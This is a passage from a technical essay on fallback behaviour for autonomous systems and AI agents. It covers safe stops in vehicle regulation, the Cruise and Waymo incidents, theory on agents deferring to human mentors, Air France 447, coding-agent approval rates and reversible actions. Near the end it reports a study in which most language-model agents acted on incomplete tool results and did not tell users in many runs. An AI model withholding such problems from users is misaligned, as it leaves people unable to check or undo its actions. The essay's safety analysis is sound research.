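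The draft doesn't prescribe where the vehicle should come to rest. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle should be at a complete stop with its parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. This could describe both a car parked in a side street and one stopped in the fast lane.

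SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a paper for the UN working group, points out that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the regulation doesn't define. In September 2026, Canada proposed that the system should have to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom listed further open questions, including what the vehicle must do after it stops.

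### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. A camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software didn't detect that a person was trapped. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

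The rule to pull over was reasonable for the crash that the car thought it had been in. Comparing it with staying put under both descriptions shows what was wrong with relying on it:

| | Another car hit the side | A person is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | The car blocks a lane | The car blocks a lane, and rescuers can reach her |
| Pull over | The lane is clear | The car drags her |

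Pulling over clears the lane if the first description is correct, but causes a terrible injury if the second is. A gate that checked both would have kept the car where it was, but only if the car's software had kept the second description among its plausible models. Instead, the software settled on the first description, which was wrong, and chose its fallback on that basis.

The car had also stopped before it did the additional harm, but it then moved again to look for a better state. A designer can guard against this by treating any movement from a stop as a new proposal that every model must approve. Regulation No. 157 is stricter, because a car that has stopped under it doesn't move again without manual input. A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so someone would have to give that input remotely or on the street.

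Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023. According to its recall notice, the cars pulled over after certain collisions when they should have stayed still. The update made them stay still in those cases. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

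Cruise estimated that, before the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to find a fault that rare, so engineers have to think of the situation and stage it, for example by placing a dummy low on the ground in front of a test car. This makes it much harder to test whether a car recognises when it shouldn't pull over than to test whether it can pull over.

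The car finished in a stable, stopped condition, so a record of whether cars reached a minimal risk condition would count this fallback as a success. The collision would still have to be reported, but SAE International's paper notes that the UN draft doesn't require a report when a conflict occurs during the fallback.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The Cruise update made cars more likely to stay where they were, which can cause problems when many cars do it at once. Two years later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut left about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco without electricity and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic, and some blocked the road.

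In an account published a few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars had to wait for an answer. The account doesn't include how many cars waited or for how long.

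By that account, the cars interpreted dark traffic lights well enough. The weak point was the procedure for sending requests to workers, which Waymo had designed when the fleet was small and seldom had to deal with many dark lights at once. A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

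Stopping in traffic is a tolerable default for one car partly because other vehicles can go round it. A dozen cars stopped at the same junction can hold up a fire engine. The safety of each stop therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping, which a test of a single vehicle doesn't reveal. Ariane 5 had a similar weakness, since its backup unit was useful only if it didn't fail at the same time as the main unit.

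Waymo paused its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. It said it would send the whole fleet information about power cuts, so the cars could cross junctions with no working traffic lights more decisively, revise its rules for requesting confirmation, and improve its emergency plans. The information about power cuts removes some of the uncertainty that made the cars ask for confirmation, but it doesn't settle what a car should do if nobody answers. A time limit would help. After it expires, the car would proceed as at a four-way stop if all its models approve, and otherwise look for a place to park. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for how a system performs when it doesn't get the remote support it expects.

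Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, while some of Waymo's cars failed to move when they should have. Neither a fixed instruction to stop nor one to clear the road would have worked in both incidents. The designer has to specify what information the vehicle needs before it moves again after stopping, and how long it may stay stopped without help.

### Agents without a stopped state

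A stopped car is acceptable partly because people have spent a century preparing for it. Roads have shoulders, cars have hazard lights, and other drivers know how to respond to them. The parking brake also holds the car still if its computer fails, so the agent doesn't have to keep making decisions.

An agent outside driving can use the same approach if it has a comparable state. In the tank case, that state could be a closed inlet. Up to 9 litres can flow in while the shut-off valve closes, so with the outlet closed, the agent must start closing the inlet before the tank holds more than 91 litres. The water level then stays constant without further commands. If the valve's motor fails, the agent needs a second way to stop the flow, just as a car that can't steer may need to stop in a straight line. Someone also has to reopen the inlet before the building runs out of water.

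Many tasks have no state in which the agent can safely stop. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to keep flying until it lands. Rebooking a cancelled flight and delivering insulin are other examples. For these tasks, telling the agent to "stop safely" names a default but doesn't specify a safe action.

Sometimes a designer can create a stopped state. An overflow pipe does this for the tank, and a hard shoulder does it for a motorway. Database software can group changes into a transaction, so that if one fails, the database returns to its earlier state. The designer still has to consider what happens when many agents stop together. If 500 coding agents lose contact with a shared service, and each stops while holding a lock on part of a database, they can halt the company's other systems even though each agent has followed its instructions.

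When a task cannot be stopped, something has to keep control of it. An airliner's autopilot disconnects when it reaches its limits and leaves the flying to the pilots, which works only if they are ready to take over.

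## Handing control to a human

When an agent can neither act nor stop safely, it can pass the problem to a person. People often know things that the agent's models leave out, such as whether anyone is working downstream of the tank today. But the effect of a handover depends on what the person does and how soon.

### Approval, an action or the controls

An agent can ask a person for three different things:

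- It can ask for approval. The agent proposes an action, and the person accepts or rejects it.
- It can ask for an action. The person chooses the next step, and the agent then resumes.
- It can give up the controls. The person does the job until she hands it back.

Approving or rejecting the agent's proposal takes the least of the operator's time, but a rejection leaves the agent without an action. If she forbids it to open a valve, for example, the tank keeps filling. She also has to recognise a dangerous proposal, whereas if she chose the action herself, she would only have to know a safe one. Taking the controls demands the most of her, because she has to understand the whole situation and stay attentive until she hands them back.

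Most theory about asking for help concerns the second kind of request. Researchers call the person who answers it a "mentor" or an "advisor".

### The pessimistic agent

An agent that learns only by trying things will eventually try something fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. It proves that such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, unless some course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever. The paper's remedy is to leave exploration to a mentor.

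Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combined a mentor with a cautious way of choosing actions. Their pessimistic agent repeats these steps:

1. It ranks its models of the world by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It works out how much each policy would earn under each of these models and selects the policy with the best worst case.
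3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct.
4. It adds a random margin to its own worst case. If the mentor's value is higher than the total, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy π under model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's own policy is

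$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose four models have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With β at 0.7 the agent keeps the first two, and with β at 0.9 it keeps the first three. Suppose also that the agent's best worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's sampled value is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent defers if the margin is below 0.3, so it has a 15% chance of deferring. If the mentor's value were only 0.55, the chance would be 2.5%. The agent therefore defers more often when the mentor might do much better, but it still defers occasionally when the possible gain is small.

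This rule ranks options by their worst case, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, and doesn't require strict unanimity. One model rating the default higher therefore isn't enough to block a proposal, and disagreement alone doesn't make the agent call the mentor. A single model has something like a veto only when it predicts no reward from a proposal, because any option with a positive worst case then looks better.

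### What the mentor guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models, and that the actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They then prove three results.

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and it can be worth more. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

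The probability of deferring also tends to zero, because the agent eventually has little left to gain from asking.

The third result is that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event that has not happened before, although the mentor may. For any such event, one can construct a model identical to the true one, except that all rewards stop permanently once the event occurs. Until then, both models fit the data equally well, so no evidence can favour the true model over the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the second model. Any action that causes the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either picks another action or defers. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, provided that a program could recognise it within set limits on time and memory.

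The chance of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the initial probability of its doomed twin divided by that of the true model. If the true model starts at 1% and its twin is a thousand times less likely, β has to be 0.9999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. An agent that keeps that much of its belief will take some very strange models seriously. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could raise the true model's probability before the agent starts.

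The guarantee concerns only who takes the last action before a disaster. Suppose the agent lets the tank fill until every available action would cause a flood. Its worst-case value falls to zero, so it defers to the mentor, and the flood counts as the mentor's. The agent has some reason to avoid this, since the flood would reduce its future reward under the pessimistic model, but the theorem doesn't ensure that it will. A designer can get a stronger guarantee by applying the theorem to an earlier event, such as letting the water rise too high for the mentor to prevent a flood. If that has never happened either, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't do it.

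The protection also lapses once there is a precedent, so if the mentor has ever let the tank overflow, the agent may do the same. The agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones. Its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models, so it serves as a standard for practical designs to approximate.

The agent may defer at any step, so the mentor has to be available at every step. In the mathematics, the environment does not change while she decides.

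### A simpler agent with the same dependence

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. The agent believes that a large loss, −L, is possible, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of a large loss. Whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. A mentor also takes over at random times for longer stretches so that the agent can learn from her.

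They prove that the agent does about as well as its best mentor on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of its first T steps, a rate the earlier paper lacked. The random takeovers become rarer, but slowly. In the schedule used for the proof, the chance of starting one at step t is $t^{-1/3}$, and each lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, meaning a reward counts 1% less for each step of delay, then by the millionth step the agent acts for about 100 steps at a time and the mentor for about 230. The mentor is therefore still in control about 70% of the time, and her share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

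Ebtekar and Cohen describe human mentors as operators "available to take the wheel as needed", but also allow trusted AI policies as mentors. An AI mentor could answer immediately, but someone would have to establish that its policy is safe.

### Delegating when the models disagree

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) comes closer to a unanimity gate. Its agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The agent picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action only if every hypothesis it still holds gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

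The agent takes an action only if its hypotheses all agree that the advisor might take it. That guarantees the action is safe only if the advisor never does anything unsafe. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that permanently reduces the reward the agent can get, and that she takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. A real operator occasionally makes a fatal mistake, and the agent may copy any mistake that its hypotheses all agree the operator might make.

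The agent eventually stops delegating because it learns from each delegation. When it delegates, its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so it learns something about which are true from her choice. Its initial uncertainty is limited, so it can't keep learning forever. In Kosoy's bound, an agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead needs only about ten times as many delegations, all else equal.

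The number can still be large. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, which lets it take small risks but might also remove the truth. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time. These are the limits that follow from the inequalities in Kosoy's proof:

| Discard threshold | Average number of delegations, at most | Chance of discarding the truth, at most |
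|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,200 | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 61,000 | 0.9% |

An agent may do much better than these limits, but a designer who wants more protection against losing the true hypothesis has to plan for more calls to the advisor.

### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that no method can guarantee safety in general without asking for help often. If the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

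The proof divides the possible situations into many kinds, where advice about one kind doesn't help with the others. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of situation, and asks for advice about only 100 of those kinds. In the other 900, it has to guess between two actions, so it guesses wrong about 45,000 times. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

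The agent can do better if advice carries over between similar situations and the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. It then mostly follows what it has learned, and asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

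Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Earlier results of this kind, including Kosoy's, assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them. The newer method allows infinitely many. However, the number of requests depends heavily on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. The 2024 bound grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ over T decisions, and the 2025 bound like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million decisions, leaving out constant factors, the agent would ask for help on these shares of them:

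| Features | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The 2025 paper describes its bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. It suggests giving the agent a stock of past examples so that it asks fewer questions. The method also needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody has one yet for complex environments.

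Other designs directly limit mistakes about when to ask for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) lets the user cap the share of missed opportunities, which are cases where the agent acted alone but help would have improved the result. If help would improve 40 of 200 decisions and the cap is 10%, the agent may act alone in at most four of those 40. Every miss counts equally toward the cap, so the four could include the flood.

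Even the best of these methods may call on a human when none is available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and proposes an agent that abstains in unfamiliar situations instead. This is a good substitute where abstaining is harmless, but in the tank case it means returning to the no-op.

### How quickly people take over

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long human drivers take to respond when an automated car signals them to take over, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something that took their eyes off the road, and they responded faster in urgent situations.

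Many of these experiments took place in simulators with participants who knew that a request would come. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied 26 drivers under no time pressure, and the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to respond. Regulation No. 157 normally gives a driver ten seconds, which is enough for most people in these studies but not for the slowest.

In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. On the motorway bend described earlier, a car whose wheels stay straight leaves its lane after about 1.4 seconds, which is half the average response time, so the system has to keep steering while it waits for the driver.

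### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the flight computers could no longer determine the plane's speed. The autopilot disconnected, and because the captain was resting outside the cockpit, the two co-pilots had to take over. At the same time, the plane lost its automatic protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift.

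According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

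The computers correctly rejected the airspeed readings, and qualified pilots were in their seats. But the pilots got control suddenly, at night, with unreliable instruments and less protection than usual. They had not trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

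The probes gave bad readings for only about a minute. Pilots can keep a cruising plane close to its normal speed without an airspeed reading by holding suitable pitch and engine power settings, and the crew's emergency procedure relied on this. A system that held such settings while the crew worked out what was wrong might have got the plane through that minute, although it would also have had to cope with turbulence.

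The accident also shows a weakness in the theory. Cohen and Hutter count it as a success when the agent eventually stops calling its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy stays fixed. But people lose skills they don't practise. In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that would have prepared them. An agent that calls its operator once a year may reach someone who is worse at the job than when the agent started, so operators need regular practice even during long periods without calls.

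### How people supervise AI agents

Coding agents have the opposite problem, which is that they ask for permission too often. In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the proposed actions may have been harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has just approved a dozen harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely.

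Many users stop giving individual approvals. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This approach works only if someone is watching and can act before the damage is done.

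On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures come from one company and one product, and mostly cover software work that people can inspect and undo. They don't measure how often someone would catch a command that does permanent damage.

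A unanimity gate could reduce the number of approval requests by sending the operator only the proposals that the models disagree about. She would then see fewer harmless ones, so a past approval rate of 93% would be a poor guide to what she should approve. The agent could tell her that these proposals have already failed a check, so that she doesn't approve them out of habit.

### The waiting time

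Suppose the tank agent calls an operator when the level is 60 litres. She answers after 12 minutes, but the tank overflows after 8. Even a perfect answer would come too late to prevent the overflow, so a handover needs a second default action for the agent to take while it waits.

If that default is a no-op, 60 litres will flow in during the 12 minutes, so the agent has to call while the tank holds no more than 40 litres. Alternatively, it can call at 60 litres and fall back on closing the inlet, which it must start to do before the level passes 91 litres. At the usual 5 litres a minute, it can wait six minutes for an answer and then close the inlet at 90 litres, so that the tank is full but stable when the operator arrives.

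The designer should plan for slow answers as well as typical ones. If the operator usually replies in 4 minutes but takes 12 minutes one time in 20, a no-op from 60 litres will cause a flood on one call in 20. The 12 minutes has to include everything she does before the danger is over. She may need 6 minutes to notice the message, 4 to find out whether anyone is downstream and 2 to reach the valve. A test that measures only how soon she opens the message would miss the last 6 minutes.

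The second default should not depend on the operator, who may not answer, or on the communication link, which may have caused the delay. It must also pass the same checks as any other default. If the models also disagree about closing the inlet, the agent must call the operator early enough that the no-op is safe until the operator has finished.

### What a usable request contains

A message that says only "models disagree, please advise" passes on the agent's confusion along with the decision. To answer usefully, the operator needs to know:

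- What is happening now and how fast it is changing, for example that the tank is at 60 litres and rising by 5 a minute.
- What the agent proposed and which prediction blocked it, such as possible injury to people in the channel.
- What the agent doesn't know that she might be able to find out.
- What she can choose, including at least one option that is safe under every model if there is one.
- When the agent needs her answer, and what it will do if it doesn't get one.
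- What it has already done, especially if she is about to take the controls.

For the tank, the agent could message the operator to ask whether anyone is in the channel and offer her three choices: open the outlet, close the inlet, or take over herself. It would also tell her that the inlet will close automatically in six minutes, so she can decide whether to hurry. If closing the inlet would leave a hospital without water, she has a reason to answer sooner, or to choose a different fallback beforehand.

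A well-chosen question can also save time. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that each balanced question with m possible answers cuts the chance of a wrong action by at least a factor of m. A question is balanced if every possible answer rules out enough of the wrong hypotheses. Two such questions with four answers each would reduce the chance to at most 1 in 16. The proof assumes that the answers are informative, and asking the operator twice about a channel she can't see doesn't help. The agent should send the question to someone who can look, or tell her how to find out.

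Like an approved plan, the operator's answer needs an expiry time, because workers may enter the channel after she has looked. The agent should check her answer against its current models before acting, and keep the inlet closed if the models disagree again.

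## Reversible steps and information gathering

An operator can settle the models' disagreement about the tank by looking at the channel. Sometimes the agent can settle it without her, by opening the valve slightly and measuring what happens downstream. A step like this has two separate advantages as a default. The agent can undo it, and the agent learns something from it.

### Two different properties

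A reversible action is one after which the agent can still reach the earlier state, or one as good, at acceptable cost. An information-gathering action is one whose result different plausible models predict differently, so the result is evidence against some of them. An action can have either property without the other:

| | Informative | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Opening the valve slightly and reading a gauge downstream | Renaming a file |
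| Irreversible | Emptying the tank into the channel to see whether it floods | Deleting the only copy of a file |

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, separates the state of the world from what the agent knows. The ideal test changes only what the agent knows. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before it gets a reply. It can check the account to find out whether the money has gone, without changing anything. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests of how agents recover from faults, describes a common alternative, in which the software retries the payment and charges the customer twice.

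### Getting back under every model

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define reversibility for a robot that explores unfamiliar ground. Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$E_{m \sim \beta}\big[P_m(\pi_r \text{ leads home from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta,$$

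where β gives the probability of each model $m$. This is an average over models, so it is weaker than a unanimity gate. If return is certain under models that hold 95% of the probability and impossible under the others, the policy is safe at δ = 0.9. A unanimity gate would require the probability of return to be at least δ under each model separately, and would reject it.

The same return policy also has to work in every model. Suppose a robot has two equally likely models. Both include a way home, but it is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the wrong path is a dead end. The robot then has only a 50% chance of getting home.

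Averaging the models hides this kind of risk. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the gate, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting home.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

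| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model to check for a 98% chance of return did just as badly. But requiring a 100% chance ruled out exploration altogether, so an agent that must be certain of return under every model may be unable to test anything.

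### Learning which actions are irreversible

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover calculates whether it can return, which requires models of the terrain. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from experience instead. They define the degree of reversibility of action $a$ in state $s$ as the best chance that any policy has of getting back within $K$ steps:

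$$\varphi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{back in } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid s, a).$$

One way to estimate reversibility is to train a neural network on pairs of observations from the agent's past to guess which came first. If grass is always green before it is brown, the network learns the order easily, and the change is probably irreversible. If two observations occur in either order equally often, the agent can probably move between them freely.

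They tested this in a small simulated garden, where walking on the grass spoils it and a stone path leads to the goal. An agent that rejected any action with an estimated reversibility below 0.2 learned to reach the goal more slowly than usual, but it spoiled no grass during training. However, the network that made the estimates had to learn from earlier runs in which an agent moved at random and spoiled some grass. This is acceptable in a simulation but not where the first irreversible mistake does serious harm.

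Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that their measure is at least half the true chance of return under the agent's current policy, so a value of 0.05 means the true chance is at most 10%. A high value doesn't guarantee that the chance is high. A gate can therefore use the measure to identify irreversible actions, but it still lacks the assurance it needs that an action is reversible.

Whether a step counts as reversible also depends on $K$. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, one example push takes at least 17 moves to undo, so it would count as irreversible if $K$ were 10. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method because it judges reversibility over a short, fixed period and uses one threshold everywhere.

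### Undoing the actions of software agents

Software seems well suited to reversible steps, because a computer can save a copy before it changes anything. In 15 trials, *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions so that it can cancel them together, took a median of about 4 milliseconds to roll back changes to files. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27, and reports that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

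Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- The agent has a full record of that state.
- It can write the state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

Deleting a message from a public page does not meet the last condition if anyone has already read it, so a step can be reversible for the agent but not for the people it affects.

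Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show how undoing an agent's action can do harm. In one, an agent edited a file, and another writer then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the other writer's work every time. A more careful method, which compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, preserved that work. When both edits were on the same line, this method made no change and left the conflict unresolved. In another experiment, an agent saved a change in Git, a system that records successive versions of a project, and a colleague then saved another change. The standard undo command removed the colleague's change from the project's latest version and left the agent's in place. They chose these cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such failures occur.

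Designers can't rely on labels to identify reversible actions either. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his ratings matched the original labels in only 75 of 148 cases, and in 67 he judged the tool's effects harder to undo. Much of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

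*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. The gate scores each step of the undo from 0 to 1 using hand-written rules, and blocks the action if any score is below 0.8. Across six language models and three simulated customer-service settings, average task reward rose with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 in the airline setting, but one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in the retail setting. Task reward doesn't directly measure harm, so the results show how much the gate interferes with finishing tasks but not how much damage it prevents.

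### The case for a cheap test

The argument for gathering information is that a small test can restore agreement when the models disagree, and little is lost if it doesn't. The SafeCommit experiment described earlier supports this, since the agent never fell back on its default when it could make up to two checks. But those checks always gave a correct answer and changed nothing in the world.

A test that does change something must be acceptable under every model, including the models it may prove wrong. For example, an agent can't test whether a channel is blocked by sending in so much water that it would flood if it were. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) follows this principle. Its algorithm starts with actions known to be safe and uses what it learns from them to judge similar ones, so the set of actions known to be safe grows gradually.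 An agent can't use this method if it has no safe test to start from.

A failed test may also do more harm than it seems to, because time passes while the agent waits for the result. Under drift, the agent may be unable to recover what it loses by waiting. Waiting can also leave the agent unable to undo an action. *NaSh* (2025) notes that some online services may allow users to undo an action only within a time limit. If a booking is refundable for an hour and a check takes two hours, the agent has to cancel or accept the booking before it knows the result.

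Reversibility may also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents whose tools returned incomplete information. In one set-up, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know that an action needs undoing may miss the chance to undo it.

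### What a test is worth to the tank agent

Economists define the value of information as how much knowing something beforehand improves a decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, calculated it for a choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Removing all the uncertainty would be worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on which plausible probability distribution was correct. If that information cost £250 per patient, it would be worth buying under some distributions but not others, so a unanimity gate could block the research as well as the treatment.

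A test is valuable to a gated agent even under a model that treats the channel as certainly clear. The agent can't open the valve while another model recommends against it, and the test may change that recommendation. The usual calculation gives the test no value under the clear-channel model, because it assumes that without the test the decision maker would follow that model and open the valve straight away.

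Suppose the tank holds 60 litres and the agent has two models that it considers equally likely. In one the channel is clear, and in the other it is blocked. Opening the valve fully is harmless if the channel is clear but causes £15,000 of damage if it is blocked. The agent can also shut off the inlet, which leaves the building without water and costs £400. The agent drops any model whose probability falls below 5%.

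As a test, the agent opens the valve by a fifth for one minute. This releases 2 litres, so the level rises to 63 litres instead of 65, which gives the agent 24 more seconds. Even a blocked channel can hold 10 litres, so the test is safe under both models. Two minutes later, a gauge in the channel shows whether the water has drained away, but it is wrong 10% of the time. After one reading, the model it contradicts still has a probability of 10%, which is too high to drop that model. A second matching reading reduces the probability to 1.2%.

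If both readings show a clear channel, the agent opens the valve. Otherwise, it closes the inlet. These are the expected costs, assuming that the gauge's errors are independent:

| | Channel clear | Channel blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet at once | £400 | £400 |
| Test twice, then decide | £76 | £546 |

If the channel is blocked, testing has a higher expected cost than closing the inlet, even though the test is free, because there is a 1% chance that both readings are wrong and the agent floods the channel. A comparative gate whose default is to close the inlet therefore rejects the test. Testing is better on average when the chance of a clear channel is above 31%. A designer who wants the agent to test must allow it to accept a small expected loss under some models. If the gauge is stuck and gives the same wrong answer twice, the expected cost with a blocked channel rises to £1,860,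 so a second instrument would be more useful than a second reading.

The delay also limits how many tests the agent can run. Each test takes three minutes, and the level rises by 13 litres in that time, reaching 73 litres after one test and 86 after two. The agent must start closing the inlet before the level passes 91 litres, but a third test would take the level to 99. If the channel then turned out to be blocked, the tank would overflow at a cost of £10,000.

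If the first two readings conflict, the models are equally likely again. A third test could then save at most £400 if the channel is clear, but would cost an extra £9,600 if it is blocked. Even a perfect third reading would be worth waiting for only if the chance of a clear channel were above 96%, so the agent should close the inlet.

### When evidence increases disagreement

The gauge can restore agreement because it is usually right under both models. When models disagree about what a result means, observing it can make them disagree about the action too.

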